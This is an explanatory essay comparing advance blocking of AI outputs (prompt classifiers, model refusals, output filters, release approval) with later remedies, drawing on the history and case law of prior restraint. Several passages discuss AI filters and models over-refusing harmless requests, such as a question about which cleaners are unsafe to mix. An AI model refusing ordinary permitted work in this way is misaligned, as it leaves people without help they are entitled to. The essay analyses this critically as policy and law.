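# Blocking AI Outputs in Advance or Remedying Harm Afterwards: What the Law of Prior Restraint Teaches

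## What advance blocking, later remedies and prior restraint are

Advance blocking, or gating, is any check that can stop an AI output or access to an AI model before the user receives it. An after-the-fact remedy is a response once the output exists: a website takes the material down, a company corrects an error or suspends an account, a court awards damages, a regulator imposes a fine, or a prosecutor brings charges. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use both methods, and lawmakers who regulate those companies must decide which to require.

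Courts faced a similar choice over pamphlets, newspapers and films long before chatbots existed. In American law, a government order or licensing rule that forbids expression before it takes place is a prior restraint, and a civil or criminal penalty imposed afterwards is a subsequent punishment. American judges allow subsequent punishment in many cases where they would strike down a prior restraint. People disagree about whether judges, or anyone else, should be equally wary of blocking AI outputs in advance.

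### Where a service can stop an answer

Suppose someone cleaning a bathroom has a headache and asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Almost everyone who asks this wants to avoid the gas, but a very few want to make it. The company that runs the chatbot, or someone with power over that company, can stop the answer at five points.

The earliest stage is the release of the model. A developer can keep a model to itself, or keep it on its own computers and let customers send requests through an API, a channel that connects their software to the model. It can also publish the model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the model's design, make up a working AI model. Anyone can then copy them. A government could also intervene at this stage. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider "approval regulation", under which a developer would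 have to show an agency that a model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or opening API access. Their templates are the American agencies that certify aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A block at this stage is blunt because it stops every question, including the one about cleaners.

Websites that host other people's models can also block them, sometimes only after the models have been used. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes one such case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on posts from a notoriously hateful board of the forum 4chan. The model posted more than 30,000 messages on that board before Kilcher shut it off. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click. Three days later the site's chief executive suggested that it could stay up with more warnings and fewer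 easy ways to run it, but staff eventually blocked access completely. The block did not remove the messages already on the board or the copies already on people's computers, but it did stop new downloads, which shows that the same decision can be both a remedy for earlier outputs and an advance block on later ones.

The next point of control is the user's account, where a company can ask for proof of age or identity, reserve risky features for customers it has vetted, or shut out a person it has caught misusing the service. These checks depend on who the user is, regardless of the request.

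The prompt, which is the text the user types, comes next. Many services run it through a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels a request or an output as allowed or blocked. A classifier might well label the bathroom question as a request for a chemical weapon. That would be a false positive, a harmless request or output that the system wrongly blocks. To limit the effect of such mistakes, some services use a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

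If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse, because developers train their models to decline certain requests. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates an ordinary answer, so the refusal can be partial. For example, the model might name the products to keep apart but leave out the quantities that produce the most gas. The refusal can also change with the wording of the question.

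The last check applies to the model's output. A second classifier can screen the text before the user gets it, which lets the company judge the actual answer rather than guess from the question. But many chatbots display an answer as the model generates it, so a check that runs at the same time may cut the text off after the user has read half of it.

After that, only remedies remain, and which remedies help depends on where the output went. If one person read it in a private chat, nobody can take it down, but the company can send a correction, suspend the account or call the police. If the user posts it publicly, the platform can remove it, and someone it harms, such as a neighbour shown in a fake photograph, can sue the user and perhaps the company. Regulators can impose fines, and prosecutors can bring charges. All of this requires somebody to notice the harm, and much of it requires somebody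 to find the person responsible. But a court that acts afterwards knows what the output was and what it did, while a filter has to rely on a prediction.

### From the licenser to Blackstone

The law of prior restraint grew out of a system in which every book in England needed permission. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), after the restoration of Charles II in 1660 the government could already ban particular texts and punish their printers, but it could not check the content of books before publication. A royal decree of 1637, and then Parliament's rules during the civil war period, had required such checks, and the Licensing Act of 1662 restored them.

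*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, available in full on British History Online, divided licensing by subject. Judges and the Lord Chancellor licensed law books, the Secretaries of State licensed history and affairs of state, and the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry. Almost everything else, from divinity to medicine, went to the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Bishop of London or the heads of the universities. The licenser had to certify that a book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the Church, the government, or "good life or good manners". He kept a copy so that nobody could change the text after approval. Printing without a licence was an offence even if the book contained nothing objectionable.

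Parliament let the Act lapse for good in 1695 with little talk of liberty. Deazley shows that the Commons complained mainly about trade, because the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, had used the system to monopolise the Latin classics and sell bad editions at high prices. The Commons also observed that the Act had failed in its purpose, and that the ordinary law could punish seditious writers anyway, a point that contains most of the later doctrine on prior restraint.

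William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries* taught law to generations of Americans, turned it into a principle in the 1760s. In the passage that *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* reprints, he wrote that liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". He argued that a licenser subjects everyone's opinions to one man's prejudices, whereas punishment follows a fair and impartial trial. He added that the threat of punishment applies only to abuses of the press, while a press under an inspector can never serve any good purpose.

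The liberty of the press that Blackstone described was narrow. Once someone had published a libel, the state could impose a fine or corporal punishment, and in a criminal case the truth of the statement was no defence. American critics objected that publishers who needed no licence could still fear prosecution, and later American law protects much speech from punishment as well as from censorship. Blackstone's view that restraint before publication is worse than punishment afterwards survived this criticism.

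### *Near v. Minnesota*

The leading American case for the ranking is *Near v. Minnesota*. A Minnesota statute of 1925 let officials ask a judge to close down, as a public nuisance, any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical. In the autumn of 1927, Jay Near's *Saturday Press* ran nine issues of accusations that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in Minneapolis while the police chief and other officials looked away. The chief had stopped vendors from selling the paper, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on the case. Then the county attorney, whom the paper had also criticised, went to court. The judge permanently forbade Near to publish any "malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper". If Near disobeyed, he could be fined up to $1,000 or jailed for up to a year.

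Minnesota's highest court upheld the order because it reasoned that later remedies did not work, since victims of scandal seldom sued and libel prosecutions failed to stop the harm. People who want AI companies to block more outputs in advance often make a similar argument today.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The vote was five to four, according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes did not deny that scandal does damage, but he argued that a power to prevent publication would do worse damage, and that officials with a grievance could still sue for libel. He quoted James Madison, the chief author of the First Amendment, who thought it better to let a few of the press's "noxious branches" grow than to injure the healthy ones by pruning them. The majority also declined to ask whether Near's charges were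 true, because in its view the freedom to publish first did not depend on proof of truth.

Hughes allowed exceptions. In wartime a government may prevent the obstruction of recruiting, or the publication of the sailing dates of troop ships and the number and location of troops. Several justices revisited this wartime exception in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). A government may also act against obscenity, and against incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government by force. The opinion left open how far judges may forbid publication to protect private rights. *Near* itself concerned charges of official misconduct, where the argument against censorship is strongest. It does not settle how much of that argument applies to a recipe for poisonous gas.

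A judge had restrained Near, rather than a licensing official, and Minnesota had let him defend himself by proving that his charges were true and his motives good. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this made no difference, because under the order Near had to satisfy the judge in advance or risk punishment for contempt. Hughes reasoned that if a legislature could require that, it could also require publishers to satisfy an administrative officer, and from there it was "but a step to a complete system of censorship". A licensing scheme applies to everyone and a court order only to a speaker whom a judge has singled out, but both make it illegal to speak without first getting the state's permission.

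Courts treat some prior restraints more leniently than others. Mark and Scher separate "classic" restraints, which are presumptively unconstitutional, from "administrative" ones, which courts are more likely to permit. In their scheme, classifying AI research as secret would be a classic restraint, and requiring approval before a model's release would be an administrative one. Courts have allowed licensing in a few fields under procedural conditions called the Freedman safeguards, which require a prompt decision and quick judicial review and place the burden of proof on the censor.

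### Overbreadth and the chilling effect

Prior restraint concerns when a rule acts, while overbreadth concerns how much it covers. An overbroad rule restricts a substantial amount of protected expression along with what it may lawfully forbid. A rule can have either fault without the other.

The governing board of Los Angeles International Airport, for example, banned all "First Amendment activities" in the central terminal area, and in 1984 an officer used the ban to stop a minister from handing out religious leaflets. An airport may have good reason to keep leafleters from clogging a walkway, but this ban also covered talking, reading and wearing campaign buttons. The U.S. Supreme Court noted this breadth in *Airport Comm'rs v. Jews for Jesus, Inc* (1987) and unanimously struck down the ban.

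Most cases are closer, because nearly every rule covers something it should not. *Broadrick v. Oklahoma*, a 1973 decision reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, set the threshold for overbreadth. Oklahoma had barred its civil servants from taking part in political campaigns. Three of them had campaigned for a commissioner of the agency where they worked and had asked colleagues for money, which the state could plainly forbid. They argued that the law was still void because it might also cover innocent acts by other people. The Court disagreed, five to four, holding that overbreadth must "not only be real, but substantial as well", relative to what the law may legitimately cover.

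The U.S. Supreme Court restated the test for overbreadth in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had made nearly $2 million by selling noncitizens a fictitious route to citizenship, and prosecutors charged him under a statute against "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration. A lower court had found the statute overbroad because, in everyday English, those words would cover a person who urged an undocumented immigrant to take shelter during a natural disaster. The justices read the words in their narrower criminal-law sense and upheld the statute. They explained that a court can strike down a whole law only if there are realistic examples of unconstitutional applications and these are substantially out of proportion to the lawful ones. A classifier can be judged in a similar way, by how many harmless requests it stops for each harmful one.

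Hansen's own fraud had no protection, but he could raise this argument on behalf of strangers because of the chilling effect, which is the lawful expression that people or firms give up because they fear a penalty or a mistake. For example, a charity worker who hears of the immigration statute and cannot tell how a prosecutor would read "encouraging" might stop telling undocumented families where the storm shelters are. No official would have censored the worker, and no court would hear of the case. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the standard analysis, which treats the effect as deterrence and makes uncertainty about how the law will apply central to it. Youn (2013) follows Schauer and defines the effect as the indirect deterrence of a speaker by a government action.

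The idea complicates Blackstone's ranking, because the prospect of a penalty after publication can stop people from publishing at all. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Broadrick*, repeated an earlier warning that the threat of sanctions may deter speech "almost as potently as the actual application of sanctions".

### Whom these rules bind

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and through the Fourteenth Amendment it also binds states and cities. It does not bind private companies, so Hugging Face did not need a court's permission to remove GPT-4chan. A user has no First Amendment claim against a chatbot company over anything the company's own filter blocks, whether that is the question about cleaners or every question about bathrooms. A contract or a discrimination statute might conceivably help the user.

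Prior restraint law may be binding when a government imposes the block, for instance through a statute that requires a filter or an agency that must approve a model before release, although lawyers dispute whether an AI output is speech at all. For filters that companies choose to run, the cases are only a source of reasoning. They are still useful because judges have long dealt with problems that filter designers also face, such as who bears the burden of proof and how much error to tolerate.

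There are five broad positions on blocking AI outputs in advance. Some people would extend the strong American presumption against advance suppression to AI and rely mainly on later remedies. Others argue that certain harms cannot be repaired, so any output that could cause one must be blocked in advance. A third group thinks timing is a distraction, since a ruinous damages award can silence people as thoroughly as a censor can, and would judge any rule by how much lawful expression it suppresses. Some lawyers doubt that prior restraint doctrine fits AI at all, because it developed around human speakers and government censors. A fifth group would accept advance blocking if whoever does it follows fair procedures. The disagreement is partly about principle, but much of it is about facts: how much harmless material the filters stop, whether fear of liability suppresses more than blocking does,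 how well later remedies repair the damage, and whether a block keeps a determined person from getting the same thing elsewhere.

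## The case for a strong presumption against blocking in advance

People who hold this position accept that some AI outputs do harm and that the law may punish whoever is responsible, but they object to blocking outputs in advance. If a government requires an output or a model to pass a check before anyone sees it, they want judges to treat that requirement like a licensing law for newspapers and strike it down unless the need is exceptional. The law of prior restraint binds only governments, so they can only use the same arguments to advise a company that filters its own chatbot to block rarely and rely mainly on later remedies.

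### Why a censor suppresses more than a prosecutor

In the middle of the twentieth century, some American judges and scholars wanted to drop the distinction between prior restraint and subsequent punishment. Thomas Emerson, a Yale law professor, defended it on practical grounds in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955). He argued that a censor will suppress more than a prosecutor applying the same rule, because the two jobs work differently. Emerson mostly had in mind an official who must approve a film or a book. An AI filter does a similar job without the official, and some of his reasons apply to it better than others.

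He argued first that censorship reaches more speech than prosecution does. A prosecutor looks at the few publications that somebody has complained about, while a censor inspects everything and so has many more chances to say no. This argument applies more strongly to AI filters than to any human office, because a classifier can read every prompt that every customer sends. At that scale, even a low error rate produces many errors. If people sent a chatbot ten million harmless requests a day and its filter wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would block ten thousand of them.

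Suppression is also easier in advance. A prosecution takes money, staff and time, so officials think hard before they start one, whereas a censor needs only "a simple stroke of the pen". Once a filter is running, it blocks outputs automatically. Each further block costs the company almost nothing, but the user has to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Engineers may have thought carefully about how strict to make the filter, perhaps more carefully than a censor who reviews dozens of films a month thinks about each one, but nobody considers the particular request before the filter blocks it.

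Emerson worried about delay because a film might be stale or unprofitable by the time its owner won the right to show it. This concern mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot's filter, which usually decides within seconds. It does apply when an agency might hold up the release of a whole model for months, or when a customer has to wait for a company to confirm their identity.

A criminal defendant has the presumption of innocence, strict rules of evidence and usually a jury. A film distributor who faced a censor had none of these protections, and courts that later reviewed the censor's decision tended to defer to his expertise. A chatbot user has even less protection. If a classifier labels the question about bathroom cleaners as a weapons request, the user has no hearing at which to explain the headache. Unlike the distributor, the user can add the explanation and try again immediately, but a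 poisoner can type the same explanation, so a cautious company will not give it much weight.

Emerson's complaint about secrecy applies only partly to AI filters. He thought censors escaped criticism because they worked informally and out of sight, and the public seldom learned their reasons. Users can normally see that a chatbot has refused, but not which rule or score led to the refusal, and they may not notice an unannounced fallback. However, the public can test a filter in a way it could not test a censor such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, because anyone with an account can send it a thousand harmless questions and publish the number it refuses.

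Emerson thought the most significant reason was the censor's own incentives. "The function of the censor is to censor," he wrote, and a censor who finds nothing to suppress has no career. Such officials also hear mostly from people who want more suppression, because those who want less are scattered and less insistent. This largely doesn't apply to a chatbot company, since software has no career to protect and a company that refuses too many questions loses customers. But a harmful answer can also bring headlines and a lawsuit, while wrongly refusing a question about cleaners draws little attention. A law that fines a company for what its filter misses, but never for what it wrongly stops, therefore gives the company an incentive to block too much, as the censor has.

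Licensing is also simpler to enforce, because the state only has to prove that the publisher had no permit. The Licensing Act worked this way, and so would a law that required approval for AI models.

Emerson admitted that some publishers nevertheless preferred licensing because it told them in advance what was safe. An AI developer might welcome official approval for the same reason. He thought licensing was worse for the public, which gets less to read and never hears from the bolder speakers who would have published despite the risk. He also conceded that a state that punishes harshly and relentlessly can suppress more than a censor does. He expected this to be unusual in an open society, but critics of the doctrine dispute that.

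### What licences and injunctions share

Much of the case against licensing does not apply to a judge who forbids one newspaper to print one story, because the judge does not inspect everything, hears both sides and gives reasons. The encyclopedia article *Prior Restraint and Censorship* says the harder question is whether such orders deserve as much distrust as licensing.

In *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (Minnesota Law Review, 1981), Vincent Blasi argued that licensing and injunctions belong together. A licenser and a judge who issues an injunction both rule in the abstract, before the words have reached an audience. They have to guess at the harm, and people who guess at harm tend to overestimate it. Both also make speakers give up control over what they say and when, on the premise that speaking is dangerous enough to need the state's permission.

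The point about guessing applies to AI filters, but more to those that screen prompts than to those that screen outputs. The premise about permission applies to a statute that requires filters, because the state would then be treating every user as a suspect. It applies poorly to a company that filters by choice, because a company that declines to answer isn't claiming authority over what the user may say.

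An agency that had to approve every new model would act as a licenser, while an official who ordered one company to withdraw one model would act more like the judge in *Near*. If Blasi is right, a government cannot avoid the presumption by choosing the second, narrower method.

### Pressure on distributors and internet providers

Officials can stop a publication without a licensing law or an injunction. In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban anything. It reviewed books and magazines and wrote to distributors about any that a majority of its members thought objectionable for people under 18. The letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, usually reminded them that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions, and mentioned that the local police also had the list of objectionable titles.

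Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. Each time, it stopped filling orders for the listed titles, sent staff to collect unsold copies from the shops and returned them to the publishers. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what it had done. The lists included the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*, and the state's attorney general later conceded that several of the titles were not legally obscene. Adults lost access to the listed titles too, although the commission was supposedly concerned with the young.

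Four publishers sued, and Rhode Island replied that the commission only gave legal advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), Justice Brennan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that this claim was naive, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court held that the state had created a system of prior restraint without notice, a hearing or review by a judge. It considered this more dangerous than criminal law, which would at least have required the state to prove obscenity at a trial.

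Brennan also explained why the publishers had to bring the case themselves. A distributor who loses a few titles loses too little money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. When an intermediary suppresses other people's lawful expression because it fears its own liability, lawyers call it collateral censorship. An AI company is in much the same position when an official asks it to block a subject. It loses little by agreeing, and the users who lose the answers may never learn why. *Bantam Books* would limit what the official could do even if no statute required the block, although a request made without a threat would probably be lawful.

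Pennsylvania applied similar pressure to internet providers. A February 2002 law made it a crime for a provider to leave child pornography accessible through its service after the state had notified it, even if the provider had no connection with the website hosting the material. The attorney general's office went to court only once. Otherwise it sent what it called informal notices, which gave providers five days to comply.

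The providers wanted to comply, but none could then block a single web page. Most instead blocked either a whole domain name or an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Thousands of unrelated websites often shared one IP address.

Laura Blain ran the website of a community centre in rural Pennsylvania, which carried its board minutes and ice-skating schedule. On July 1, 2003, the state sent her internet provider, Epix, a notice about an unrelated page. Epix blocked the page's IP address, which Blain's site and at least 15,574 others shared, so she could no longer open her own site. She spent eight days trying to find out why, at a time when the centre was relying on the site to repair its relations with the town government that funded it. When Epix complained, the state official in charge said he already knew that this kind of blocking could affect other sites.

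Judge Jan DuBois (2004) struck down the law in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*. The parties had listed 505 notices to sixteen providers, so the state had targeted at most a few hundred pages. The plaintiffs estimated that more than one and a half million innocent sites were blocked. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the plaintiffs, gave a lower figure of more than one million in its announcement of the ruling, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law*. Even by that count, the state blocked about two thousand lawful sites for every notice it sent. DuBois warned that such counts were approximate because they came from a rough database of shared addresses, but he found that the law had caused "massive suppression" of protected speech. He also found little evidence that it had reduced the production of child pornography or the abuse behind it.

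JURIST's news report *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* (2004) quotes DuBois's conclusion that the law failed even intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient of the two tests the parties had argued over. DuBois also held that the law's procedures were too weak to justify a prior restraint. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had made that objection in *The Pennsylvania ISP Liability Law* (2003), before it sued.

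Two of DuBois's findings support the case for later remedies. AOL, then one of the largest providers, told the state that complying with two of its notices would block hundreds of thousands of innocent sites. The state let AOL leave them open, but Blain had no such influence. In more than 70 cases, the attorney general's office asked the hosting service to remove a page, and every service did. This took the material off the internet for everyone without affecting neighbouring sites. However, some hosts were abroad and might refuse, and one provider could not confirm removal at two of the five sites it was trying to have taken down.

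The numbers from *Pappert* are little help in estimating how often AI filters go wrong. Pennsylvania's blocks hit lawful sites because they shared an address with a targeted site. A classifier judges each request separately, so blocking a recipe for poison gas does not also block unrelated answers. It makes mistakes when a harmless request resembles a harmful one. DuBois's ruling on procedure applies more readily to AI, because it concerns how the state may order a block, regardless of the technology used.

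### Why better accuracy might not be enough

Emma Llansó (2020) argues in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem* that better technology cannot fix the kind of trouble seen in Pennsylvania, although many politicians and executives have expected AI to do so. Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, was writing about filters that scan posts as people upload them. She objects that such a filter makes everyone's speech wait for approval, even if approval comes quickly and the decisions are correct. Free expression law treats that requirement as a harm in itself, so reducing errors does not remove the harm.

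Even a filter that never made a mistake would enforce a rule that someone had written, and would apply it to cases the author never foresaw. If the rule were bad, as Minnesota's statute of 1925 was, the filter would enforce it every time. No jury could decide that the rule was unjust and acquit, and the public could not read the forbidden text and conclude that the censors were wrong.

Llansó's argument is strongest where people disagree about the rule, as they do about scandal or extremism, and weaker where almost everyone agrees. If a filter stopped only known images of child abuse and never made a mistake, it would be hard to name any lawful speech it had blocked. The argument would then rest on the principle that speech should not require permission, and people who do not already share that principle may reasonably ask what it protects. Better accuracy also answers much of Emerson's case,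 since he cared about the breadth and ease of prior restraint mainly because they lead to wrongful suppression.

Greater accuracy, however, does not reduce the harm to privacy, because a filter has to read everything to find the little it should stop. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Automation in Moderation*, warns that automated screening therefore creates new records that companies and the police can use for surveillance. This risk is serious for chatbots because people tell them about illnesses and failing marriages. But acting afterwards does not by itself protect privacy, since a company that wants to suspend people for misuse has to keep their conversations or at least scan them.

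Bloch-Wehba was responding to new laws, some of which followed the Christchurch massacre of 2019, which the gunman broadcast live on Facebook. Germany, Australia and the European Union told platforms to remove unlawful material faster, sometimes within 24 hours, but largely left them to work out how. Bloch-Wehba expects platforms in that position to block too much. She also thinks such laws defeat one of their supporters' aims, curbing the power of large technology companies, by giving those companies the job of policing speech with little oversight.

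Enrique Armijo argues in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal* that when a platform's AI screens posts before publication, it works much like a government prior restraint. In his view, users get no advance notice and no reasons an ordinary person could understand, and the system inevitably blocks more than it should. But he also argues that a platform's choice of what to carry is protected speech, even when software makes the choice, so a legislature that banned advance filtering would violate the First Amendment too.

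If the same reasoning covers chatbots, the presumption means that a government could rarely order an AI company to filter its outputs and could not order it to stop filtering. Anyone who thinks companies filter too much would have to persuade them to filter less. Armijo tries to persuade platforms to voluntarily adopt many of the protections that the Constitution requires of government, such as notice and a chance to appeal.

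### From filters to whole models

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, applied the argument to AI models themselves. The federal government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had then shut them down for everyone. In the 1990s EFF had challenged export controls on encryption software, and courts came to recognise that the First Amendment protects computer code because it can express ideas and technical knowledge. Citing this history, EFF argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns, because people need such tools to express themselves.

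EFF also criticized how the government had acted. Officials had imposed the controls on their own authority, without clear and fair standards, and had left alone other companies' models that EFF considered about as capable of finding security flaws. Those companies faced only a voluntary scheme that encouraged them to submit models for government testing 30 days before release. EFF added that the controls took a useful tool away from the people who repair software. It did not use the term "prior restraint", and it conceded that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation. But its complaint is close to Emerson's, since it describes an official who can suppress something quickly, without a hearing, and perhaps for improper reasons.

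EFF suspected that the motive was revenge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and the government had already tried to stop its agencies and contractors from doing business with the company. If EFF is right, *Bantam Books* is also relevant to the voluntary scheme. A company that has watched the government punish a competitor may not feel free to decline an invitation to submit its model, just as Silverstein did not feel free to ignore a letter when the police had a copy.

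The precedent about code fits this case less well. The programmers of the 1990s wanted to publish software they had written, which other people could read, whereas Anthropic's customers see only the model's answers. EFF connects the two by claiming that expression requires access to tools. This is plausible, since a government could silence a newspaper by taking away its presses. But a state may enforce the fire code at a printing works, so it doesn't follow that every restriction on a model is a restriction on speech. EFF would still need to show that this one was aimed at expression or burdened it heavily.

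### What a refused user can still say

The main reply to this position is that a chatbot's refusal does not silence anyone. Under the Minnesota order, Near risked jail if he published his accusations anywhere in the state. A person refused by a chatbot can usually write the piece without help, ask another chatbot or look in a library, and then publish the result. On this view, the company is no more a censor than a ghostwriter who turns down a job.

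Blocking a chatbot's output does little to restrict a person who already knows what to say. If a chatbot refuses to draft a savage attack on the mayor, the author loses some time and perhaps some polish, but the mayor's critics are as free to speak as before.

It works less well for a person who is asking in order to learn. The one with the headache cannot write down which cleaners are dangerous to mix, because he does not know. American courts have recognised a right to receive information as well as a right to speak, so a government that ordered chatbots to withhold the answer could not defend the order merely by saying that everyone remained free to talk. Other sources exist, but they may be slow to find or hard to understand. People who used other internet providers could still reach Blain's website, but she had eight days of trouble anyway.

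The reply also depends on people having alternatives. In seventeenth-century England, a printer's refusal to take a pamphlet was only a nuisance when another printer might accept it, but the Licensing Act was oppressive because it applied to every printer. Similarly, customers of an AI company with a strict filter can turn to other companies, but a law imposing that filter on every company would remove many of those alternatives. Heavy pressure on the few largest companies could have nearly the same effect without a law.

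The availability of alternatives complicates the argument for both sides, however. EFF argued that competitors were already catching up with Anthropic's models, to show that singling those models out made nobody safer. If so, the public also lost less when those models became unavailable. But anyone who defends a block by saying that users can easily get the same help elsewhere has to explain why a criminal can't. They might answer that a block still slows down a careless or unskilled criminal, while an honest user can bear a small delay. That could justify a filter against a few very dangerous requests, but it gives much less support to one that stops thousands of ordinary questions to hinder a poisoner who could find the same information in a chemistry textbook.

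## The case for blocking when the harm cannot be undone

Supporters of blocking in advance start from irreparable harm, the legal term for harm that neither money nor a later court order can repair. A mayor who wins a libel case gets money and a correction, but a lawsuit cannot help someone who has died in an epidemic. Supporters would block any output with a realistic chance of causing irreparable harm, and they accept that this will also stop many harmless requests.

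American law leaves some room for this argument, since Hughes wrote in *Near* that a wartime government could prevent the publication of troop ships' sailing dates. Three cases from the 1970s show how much a government must prove to use this exception. The U.S. Supreme Court decided two of them, and those may bind judges if a government orders AI companies to block certain answers. A federal trial judge decided the third, about an article on the hydrogen bomb, and no other court has to follow that ruling. None of the three binds a company that filters its own model, though the company can draw on their reasoning.

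### What a government has to prove

In June 1971 the *New York Times*, and then the *Washington Post*, began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The government asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers, four days after hearing argument. In a joint opinion of three paragraphs, the Court held that the government carried a "heavy burden" and had not met it, but did not explain what would have been enough. All nine justices also wrote separately, and the six in the majority disagreed about the test.

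Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would never have let a court stop a newspaper from publishing news. Justice Brennan would have allowed even a temporary order only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troop ship already at sea. He complained that the government had argued throughout that publication "could" or "might" do damage, and he thought such conjecture could never justify a restraint. Justice Potter Stewart believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

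Byron White voted for the newspapers even though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage. He distrusted the government's proposed test of "grave and irreparable" danger, partly because the documents would stay sealed, so later courts would have little guidance on what counted as grave enough. White also pointed out that prosecutors could charge the newspapers after publication, and might win on facts that would not justify an injunction. Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had at least twice refused to make such publication a crime, so it was not for judges to forbid it. Both opinions leave more room for a restraint that Congress has authorised.

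The three dissenters complained above all about haste. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that no judge in the case knew all the facts. Justice John Harlan would have limited judges to checking that the dispute concerned foreign relations and that the Secretary of State or of Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable harm. Under this test, courts would nearly always have accepted the government's claim of harm.

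A law that ordered chatbots to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens would be hard to justify under Brennan's test or Stewart's. Most people who ask such questions are harmless, so no single answer is sure to lead to an epidemic. Defenders of the law could reply that a risk too small to matter for one newspaper article may add up over hundreds of millions of requests. None of the nine opinions addresses this kind of risk, because the justices were ruling on a fixed set of documents and two known publishers.

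Five years later the Court gave judges a more orderly approach to the problem. In October 1975 someone murdered six members of the Kellie family in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people, and police arrested Erwin Simants the next morning. A judge feared that anyone who had read about Simants's confession could not be an impartial juror, so he barred the press from reporting it until a jury was chosen. The state's highest court narrowed the order but kept the ban on reporting confessions.

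The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976). Burger, writing for the majority this time, asked how likely the publicity was to do harm, whether a milder measure would prevent that harm, and whether the order would work. He agreed that heavy publicity was certain and might well endanger a fair trial, but he called its effect on jurors "of necessity speculative". Nobody had shown that milder measures, such as moving the trial or questioning jurors more closely, would fail. The order might also have achieved little, because the judge had no power over news organisations outside his jurisdiction and rumours would spread through a small town anyway.

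In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart*, Burger asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restraint. That discount matters for AI because people who fear a catastrophe often describe its size at length but say little about its probability. Burger's other questions also apply well to AI. A company that wants to block every question about viruses should ask whether it could check the identity of professional virologists instead, and whether the block would stop a determined person.

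### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, prepared to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, opposed nuclear weapons and thought that official secrecy kept citizens from judging them. The government sued, this time relying on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons. It admitted that some of Morland's facts were already public but argued that public facts could become dangerous once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. Chatbots combine public facts in much the same way for anyone who asks.

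In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin granted an injunction against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He feared that the article would let a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster by sparing it some blind alleys, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires heavy industry and a team of gifted scientists. His example shows how an idea that seems elementary afterwards can still save a rival a lot of time. He described French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction in the late 1930s who failed to take full account of the fact that neutrons from one fission could cause further fissions. For about a year, no other physicist noticed the mistake.

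Warren relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later judge could correct that mistake. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help to bring about a nuclear war. "Only when human life is at stake are such corrections impossible," he wrote. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he restrained only the technical portions of the article. This distinction would help a government that wanted to block instructions for making a weapon while leaving people free to discuss whether such weapons should exist.

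The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. That June the magazine's editor described on Minnesota Public Radio (1979) how Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, had written about thermonuclear weapons after a week's research in public libraries. Manning had not been in touch with the magazine. The court order barred the editor from saying whether Manning's article was accurate. Other newspapers then published the secret information, and the government dropped its case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue, unaltered, according to Morland.

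Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it has little weight as precedent. Burger's last question was whether an order could keep the secret, and the case's collapse shows that Warren's order could not, though the secret may still have been dangerous.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Economists have studied a similar choice about accidents, where the state can set safety rules beforehand or let victims sue afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four conditions that decide which works better.

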